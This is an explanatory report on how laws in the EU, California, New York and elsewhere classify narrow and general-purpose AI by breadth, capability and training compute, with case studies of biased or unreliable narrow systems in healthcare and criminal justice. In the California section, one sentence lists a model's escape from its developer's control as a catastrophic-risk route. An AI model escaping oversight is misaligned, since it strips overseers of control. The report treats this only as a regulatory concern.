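# Governing narrow AI systems and the risk from advanced AI

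## What do "narrow" and "advanced" AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) includes software as different as the formula behind a bank's credit score and the model behind a chatbot that writes computer programs. Lawmakers have tended to deal with this variety by sorting AI into kinds and giving the developers of each kind different duties. One common sorting separates systems that do a single job, usually called narrow AI, from models that can do many jobs, including the most advanced ones. A system can be both narrow and advanced, because "narrow" describes how many tasks it can do and "advanced" describes how well it does them.

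### The basic terms

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines narrow AI as AI built for a single task or a few closely related ones. Examples include systems that play chess or rank search results. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks. The same model may summarise a contract, translate it and write code.

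Much of the difference comes from training. Developers of a narrow system typically collect labelled examples of one task, such as past loans marked as repaid or defaulted, and fit a model to them. Developers of a language model start with an enormous body of text and no particular task in mind. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the same review, gives the example of a model that receives the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. A model that learns to predict well across a large share of the internet picks up grammar, facts and some programming. Developers then refine it for conversation or for a particular trade, a step called fine-tuning.

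A model is also different from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. This matters because a company can build a single-purpose product on a general-purpose model. A customer-service bot may look narrow to the customer, but under Bengio's interim definition, any system built on a general-purpose model is general-purpose.

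Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, so the systems it refers to keep changing. In May 2024, Bengio's examples of the most advanced models were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. The 2026 edition lists a dozen language systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none of the 2024 examples.

The 2026 glossary defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence would go further and exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. People often confuse AGI with general-purpose AI. *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing note from the European Parliament's research service, divided AI into "narrow" and "general" intelligence and described tools such as ChatGPT as a new wave of AGI. Bengio keeps the terms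 apart and calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept". An image generator, for example, counts as general-purpose AI but is clearly not AGI.

### Breadth, capability and autonomy

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sets out "levels of AGI", classifies systems separately by generality and performance. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones. Performance starts at "no AI" (a calculator) and rises through five levels: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill), Expert (the 90th percentile), Exceptional, and Superhuman (better than every human).

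A general system's level is the minimum it achieves on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged models such as ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging overall. They argued that breadth without reliable performance is not enough for AGI, in reply to others who had said these models already were AGI because they could address so many subjects.

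The grid has examples of narrow AI at every level, including the highest. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid and lists three systems as superhuman narrow AI: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. It calls general AI at the same level artificial superintelligence and marks it "not yet achieved".

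Classifying AI systems as either narrow or general is too coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, lists their five levels and notes their criticism that Morris and colleagues had made the property binary. Measuring generality by degree still requires deciding what counts as a task. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, looked for lists of tasks that a regulator could use. The occupational database O\*NET has a list of 19,500 task statements and another of 300 broader work activities. The longer list counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. Under one proposal they discuss, a system would have been general-purpose if it could do about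 ten tasks from an official EU list. Under a rule like this, an assistant for economists might easily qualify if the list were long but not if it were short.

Counting the tasks a system can do also makes weak systems look more general than they are. Uuk and colleagues point out that a crude autocomplete program could in theory finish any report, but badly. They therefore consider how well a system performs each task and how easily it adapts to new ones. A face-recognition system, for example, is useless without a picture of a face, whereas a general-purpose model can often learn a new category from a few examples. Morris and colleagues similarly define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Breadth and capability are separate properties, but measuring breadth requires first deciding how well a system must perform a task for that task to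 count.

Autonomy is a third property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they grade it from A.0, where the system acts only as its user dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. They adapted the scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues also grade autonomy separately from their main grid, as a feature of how people and the system interact. The same source notes a drawback to using the grid officially, because the choice of tests and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

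Autonomy can change while the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars on its own. The two might give identical advice. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Some legislative proposals target that combination and don't cover any of the three properties on its own.

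### Five systems compared

| System | Breadth | Capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | One task | Modest | Low if a loan officer decides; higher if refusal is automatic |
| Chess engine | One game | Superhuman | Complete during a game, none outside it |
| Protein-structure predictor | One task or a family of related tasks | Superhuman at its core task | Low: a scientist decides what to do with the result |
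| Small chatbot | Wide | Low on most tasks | Low: it answers prompts |
| Frontier model with tools | Very wide | High but uneven | Medium to high, depending on tools and permissions |

The model behind a credit score can be very simple. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, explain the underlying technique, regression, using the example of a class of 20 students. Their teacher plots each student's weight against height, draws the line that fits best, and uses it to estimate a new student's weight from their height. A lender can do much the same with income, debts and payment history. The output may decide whether somebody gets a mortgage, so even a system with low capability can have high stakes.

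Stockfish is far better at chess than any lender's formula is at its own task, and it plays whole games unaided. But its moves have little effect outside the game, because a chess position can be reset. This is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's power to affect the world partly by its environment. They rate systems higher if they act in physical environments, where an action may be irreversible, than if they act in simulated ones.

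The protein predictor AlphaFold appears as narrow AI in the grid just described, but Bengio and colleagues list its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI. They do so because scientists can adapt models like it to several further tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind. Yet in their glossary, they describe biological and chemical AI tools as "specialised". Both descriptions are defensible, depending on whether one counts tasks within biology or across everything people do.

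A small chatbot is general-purpose but not advanced, because it will attempt almost any request but do most of them poorly. A frontier model with tools is both broad and capable. Its developer has added software, often called scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run code, keep notes and work through a plan. Its abilities are still uneven. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems matched experts on many standardised tests but still miscounted the objects in a picture. How much such a model can do unsupervised depends heavily on what its developer or user connects it to, so a rating of the model alone may be badly wrong for the product.

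### Training compute

Capability is hard to measure, and impossible to measure before a model exists. Regulators have therefore looked for a stand-in, and the usual one is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

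Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working back through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or another 4.

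Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a small chatbot with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some ten thousand times less. Leading developers, by contrast, run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

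More compute has generally brought more ability, and Uuk and colleagues say that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might do things that a similar one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP cannot do at all. But training compute is only a loose guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. Developers can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", which passes on much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Training compute also doesn't measure breadth, since training a model for one task can take as much compute as training one for many.

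### How the categories entered policy

The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed to judge an AI application by its sector and intended use, not by whether it was narrow or general-purpose, and the draft AI Act of April 2021 kept that design. Software that sorts job applicants, for example, would be high-risk because of how hiring decisions affect people. Boine and Rolnick trace "intended purpose" to product-safety law, and think it suited the statistical software that lawmakers then had in mind. The concept did not fit GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, which OpenAI had already released in June 2020. Madiega notes that the draft contained no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, and scientists warned of a loophole because the law would govern particular uses but not the underlying models.

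Boine and Rolnick say policymakers noticed the gap and fixed it in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It seems more likely that the change was already under way and ChatGPT made it more urgent. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted a text in December 2022 that already defined a "general purpose AI system", and governments rarely negotiate such a definition in a few weeks. Uuk and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey that asked start-ups about the draft definition.

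The Council's wording covered any system that its provider intended for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or pattern detection. Uuk and colleagues objected that this might cover even simple linear regression. In the survey, 45% of start-ups said that their systems were general-purpose, and another 13% could not tell whether theirs were. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 added rules for foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. The final Act attaches some duties to high-risk uses and others to general-purpose models themselves.

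The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, draws a similar boundary and has always covered only general-purpose AI. In the interim edition, Bengio explained that time was short, and that general-purpose AI was progressing fastest and its risks were less well understood. He added that narrow AI "can also be highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective", and mentioned biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. The 2026 edition still leaves out narrow AI. Partly to complement the work of other bodies, it also concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. A narrow system's absence from the report therefore doesn't mean that experts judged it safe.

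A credit score can keep a family from getting a house, while a small chatbot may do little harm. Sorting AI systems by the breadth of tasks they can perform puts that chatbot in the same class as a frontier model. This approach still has some merit, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, and a law based on intended purpose cannot be applied when a developer declares none. How far these reasons extend, and which obligations they justify, depends on when breadth should change a developer's legal duties.

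## Where do current laws draw the line?

The European Union's AI Act makes a developer's duties depend partly on how broad its AI system is, but it has no legal category for narrow AI. One part of the Act sets duties according to a system's purpose, so there are strict duties for credit-scoring systems and hardly any for chess engines, although both are narrow. Another part sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, and it covers neither of these systems. California and New York have instead written laws for the developers of the very largest models. Elsewhere, most rules on general-purpose AI are in guidance, strategies and draft bills, many of which do not define the term.

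### Duties that depend on use

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* divides the EU's use-based rules into four tiers. The first covers banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, which are either safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or systems used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The third requires only transparency, so a chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most AI, normally including chess engines, falls into the fourth tier, minimal risk.

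The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how the system works and design it so a person can oversee it. The deployer, such as a bank that uses the system's score, has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the results. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

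The technology inside a product makes little difference to whether the product is high-risk. A lender's scoring system is high-risk because it is used to judge whether people are creditworthy, and it would still be high-risk if the lender rebuilt it on a large language model. Both parts of the Act would then apply. The company that supplied the language model would have duties for the model, and the provider of the scoring system would have duties for the finished product.

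Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system in an Annex III area can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it performs only "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as credit scoring systems. "Narrow" here describes a task too minor to affect a decision, so most systems that engineers call narrow would not qualify.

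### What makes a model general-purpose

The second part of the Act depends on the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), which the German regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*. Such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider supplies the model, whether as a download or through an online interface. Models still in research, development or prototyping do not count until they reach the market. The definition also mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data. It introduces this with the words "including where", so a model trained in another way can still qualify.

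None of this specifies how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission decided against a task list of the kind Uuk and colleagues had looked for, because it considered the possible uses of general-purpose models too numerous. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output would.

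The threshold comes from a recital to the Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters and large training sets should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size. The results show why it did not simply count parameters. One language model had 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold. Another had only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just over it.

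Compute and output are only a first filter, because the Commission lets the definition override them in both directions. Its examples of models that fall outside the definition include several trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

- A chess model fails the test because it generates neither language nor pictures from text.
- A speech transcriber passes, since it produces text, but is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does competently.
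- A music generator that sings lyrics also passes and is also excluded, for the same reason.

A weather model is excluded for the same reason as the chess model. ESM3, a protein-design model, is harder to classify because the sequences it generates represent amino acids rather than words.

The small chatbot from the earlier comparison, trained with about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is general-purpose in the ordinary sense. It is presumptively not general-purpose under the Commission's test, and the word "competently" in the legal definition probably excludes it too. The EU's legal category therefore already depends partly on capability and leaves out systems that are broad but weak.

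The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them would need to be ready to argue its case.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions. These requirements are modest, and most of them pass information down the supply chain. A bank, for example, needs information from the underlying model's supplier to explain how its loan assistant behaves.

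### Systemic risk

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general ..." and has a significant impact on the EU market. By this definition, a narrow system cannot pose a systemic risk, however much damage it might do. Regulators would have to address its dangers through the Act's use-based tiers or other legislation.

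A model can enter the class in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training has finished.

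The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission says the provider must prove this, which it might do with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading ones. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats them as reducing a risk that still exists. The provider must still meet its duties while the Commission considers the argument.

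The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class, even one below 10²⁵ FLOP, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

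Designation matters most for models that are unusually capable for their compute. A developer that trains a small model on a large one's outputs must count the computation used to generate those outputs, including any it discarded, unless the resulting data are public. But it does not have to count the computation used to train the large model. A capable small model could therefore stay well below the threshold, and the rules for models above the threshold would apply to it only if it were designated.

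Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties begin when the main training run starts and last as long as the models are in use.

The presumption increasingly covers models that are not among "the most advanced", because lawmakers fixed the threshold at 10²⁵ in 2023 and the frontier has kept moving. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite appeals from experts and member governments. *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so at some point inaction becomes hard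 to defend. Until the number changes, more and more providers will have to notify the Commission about models that are no longer near the frontier, and some will probably contest the classification.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information from providers, run its own evaluations of their models, and require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

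The AI Office sent its first requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set went to developers, including some of the world's most advanced, and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. These early requests show little about how the Commission would handle a dispute over a dangerous model.

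Enforcement is divided in roughly the same way as the duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities supervise other AI systems within their borders. Mondaq notes that the AI Office also oversees systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, while a national authority supervises a bank's scoring system, even if the bank built it on the same model.

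### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The statute defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, so a weather model could pass 10²⁶ operations without becoming a frontier model.

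The statute then divides developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report when releasing it, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few routes such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison which found that neither "catastrophic risk" nor "critical safety incident"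 has a direct counterpart in EU law.

The revenue threshold spares small companies the most expensive paperwork, but it is unrelated to a model's capabilities. Two companies could train identical models and have different duties because one has more revenue. The EU AI Act does not use a revenue threshold like this to decide which models carry systemic risk.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined the large developers it covered by how much they spent on computing. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main differences are in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU Act itself requires a report "without undue delay"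 and sets no period for general-purpose models. California's penalties go up to $1 million per violation and New York's up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both are much smaller than the EU's 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

Illinois's SB 315 likewise concerns the developers of frontier models. None of these laws deals with credit scores or hiring tools as such. A state that wants to regulate those needs a separate law, such as Colorado's on decisions like hiring and lending.

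### Two models, three thresholds

The formula from the previous section, six times parameters times training tokens, shows where a given model falls. The Commission uses the same approximation for "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

If it generates text and has no unusual limits, this is a general-purpose model in the EU. It uses only about 7% of the compute that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. For a model with 400 billion parameters and the same data:

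6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second model is at 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only 36% of California's. In the EU, its provider would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, the provider would have no duties, whatever its revenue, unless it had also trained a model above the state's threshold.

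| Parameters and tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose test (10²³) | EU systemic-risk presumption (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | Below | Below | Below |
| 8 billion, 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Above | Below | Below |
| 70 billion, 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| 400 billion, 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |
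| 1.2 trillion, 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above | Above |

A company can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the European Commission's example, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming the chips achieved half of that speed, the total comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used up to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵.

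### Twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. In a working paper from August 2026, Schwab and colleagues examined what such governments have written about general-purpose AI. Their dataset, which they are still revising, covers nineteen countries, from Kenya and Peru to Japan and the United Kingdom, and the EU. It excludes the United States and China because the most capable models come mostly from those two countries.

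Five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant instruments (statutes, guidance, strategies and bills). They extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting particular uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

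Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 101 instruments, 42 define general-purpose AI or something close to it, with 52 definitions between them. The other 59 regulate or give guidance on general-purpose AI without defining it. Only five of the twenty binding instruments include a definition, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones.

A law can sometimes work without defining general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues included instruments that deal with a harm typical of general-purpose AI, such as voice cloning, even if the instruments never mention the models. One binding instrument without a definition is a Brazilian electoral resolution on synthetic campaign material. The electoral court can act against a fake video of a candidate without knowing how many other tasks the software could do. A definition is necessary when a law gives duties to a model's developer,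 because the developer has to know whether it is covered.

Few of the 52 definitions would be much use for that purpose. More than two thirds omit the ability to perform a variety of tasks, and eighteen define generative AI only by the kind of content it produces. Half describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Many leave it unclear whether a duty would fall on the developer or on the company that uses the product. Of the jurisdictions in the study, only the EU and South Korea use a measure of capability, such as training compute, to decide which models a rule covers.

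These governments still rely heavily on regulating use. Of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset, 90 forbid a particular use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

These figures describe only the sample. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions for variety, partly based on which languages the team could read, and they warn against generalising. They also based their framework partly on the EU AI Act, so it is less surprising that the EU covers it most fully. Because they normally counted each section of a document as one provision, a long guidance paper with many sections can count for more than a short statute. The 22% therefore measures how much of the text is binding and gives little indication of how strict the binding part is.

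## How do narrow systems fail, and why is the failure hard to see?

Hospitals, courts and welfare offices used narrow systems to make decisions about people long before the EU created its high-risk tier, so researchers have had time to study what goes wrong. A developer may train a system to predict the wrong thing. A system that did well in its developer's tests may do badly elsewhere. People may disagree about what result is fair, or an institution may punish people harshly on weak evidence. Several of the systems below had passed the checks their owners thought to run.

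### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity its developer had trained it to predict, which outsiders rarely get.

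The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost made Black patients look healthier than they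 were. The researchers suggest that barriers to care and lower trust in doctors are among the reasons for the lower spending.

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which a hospital has to predict.

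In a second experiment, closer to what a developer could do, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share was 21.0% when the target was avoidable cost, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

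The usual tests missed the problem because they compare a model's predictions with its target, and this model predicted its target well. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check for the same reason. Finding the fault required a separate measure of health, broken down by race.

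### Sepsis alerts outside the developer's tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of Epic's model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

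Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions side by side on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. The new version, which each site had tuned on its own past records, had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers suggest that the original did badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order adds little.

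Even the better version raises mostly false alarms. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the model would flag about 25 of those 41, along with 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Only about one in eight flagged encounters would involve sepsis, compared with about one in four at the site with the best ratio. Because sepsis is rare, even a modest error rate among patients without it produces more false alarms than true ones.

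The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied between hospitals. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's setting. These results exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic recommends ignoring such early scores, and the exclusion removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

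A single AUC can make a model look more useful than it is. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The overall AUC was 0.89, but more than two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. The AUC was 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, among whom it is harder to tell who has sepsis.

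The results also depended on how the researchers defined sepsis. The definition Epic uses for training gave 5,832 cases. Under the one the US government uses to grade hospitals, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC rose to 0.94. A third definition, meant for public-health monitoring, gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. A vendor and a hospital could therefore honestly report quite different results for the same model.

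Hospitals have been slow to act on this evidence. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new version came out, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the original.

### COMPAS and competing definitions of fairness

COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk more often than White people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for either group. Both were describing the same scores, and their findings did not contradict each other.

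Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a risk tool cannot satisfy all the proposed criteria of fairness at once when the rate of reoffending differs between groups. The reason is an identity that links four rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
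- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk.

The identity follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying these gives the fraction of the group that it wrongly flags. Dividing by 1 − p, the fraction who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

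Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

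A high-risk rating is right 60% of the time in both groups, so the tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) for each and meets Northpointe's definition of fairness. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B, which was ProPublica's complaint. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Otherwise, equalizing the false positive rates requires the groups to have different PPVs or different shares of reoffenders missed. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% with the same PPV, for example, would mean missing about 74% of its reoffenders instead of 40%.

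Better software can't remove this choice unless it predicts perfectly, and the identity applies equally to a judge who sorts defendants into two categories. But the identity takes the base rates as given, and they may be inaccurate. Courts record arrests and convictions, which depend partly on whom the police watch. Obermeyer and colleagues make this point about policing algorithms, which they say predict measured crime. Some of the difference in base rates between two groups may therefore come from using the wrong target, as in the hospital case.

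### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

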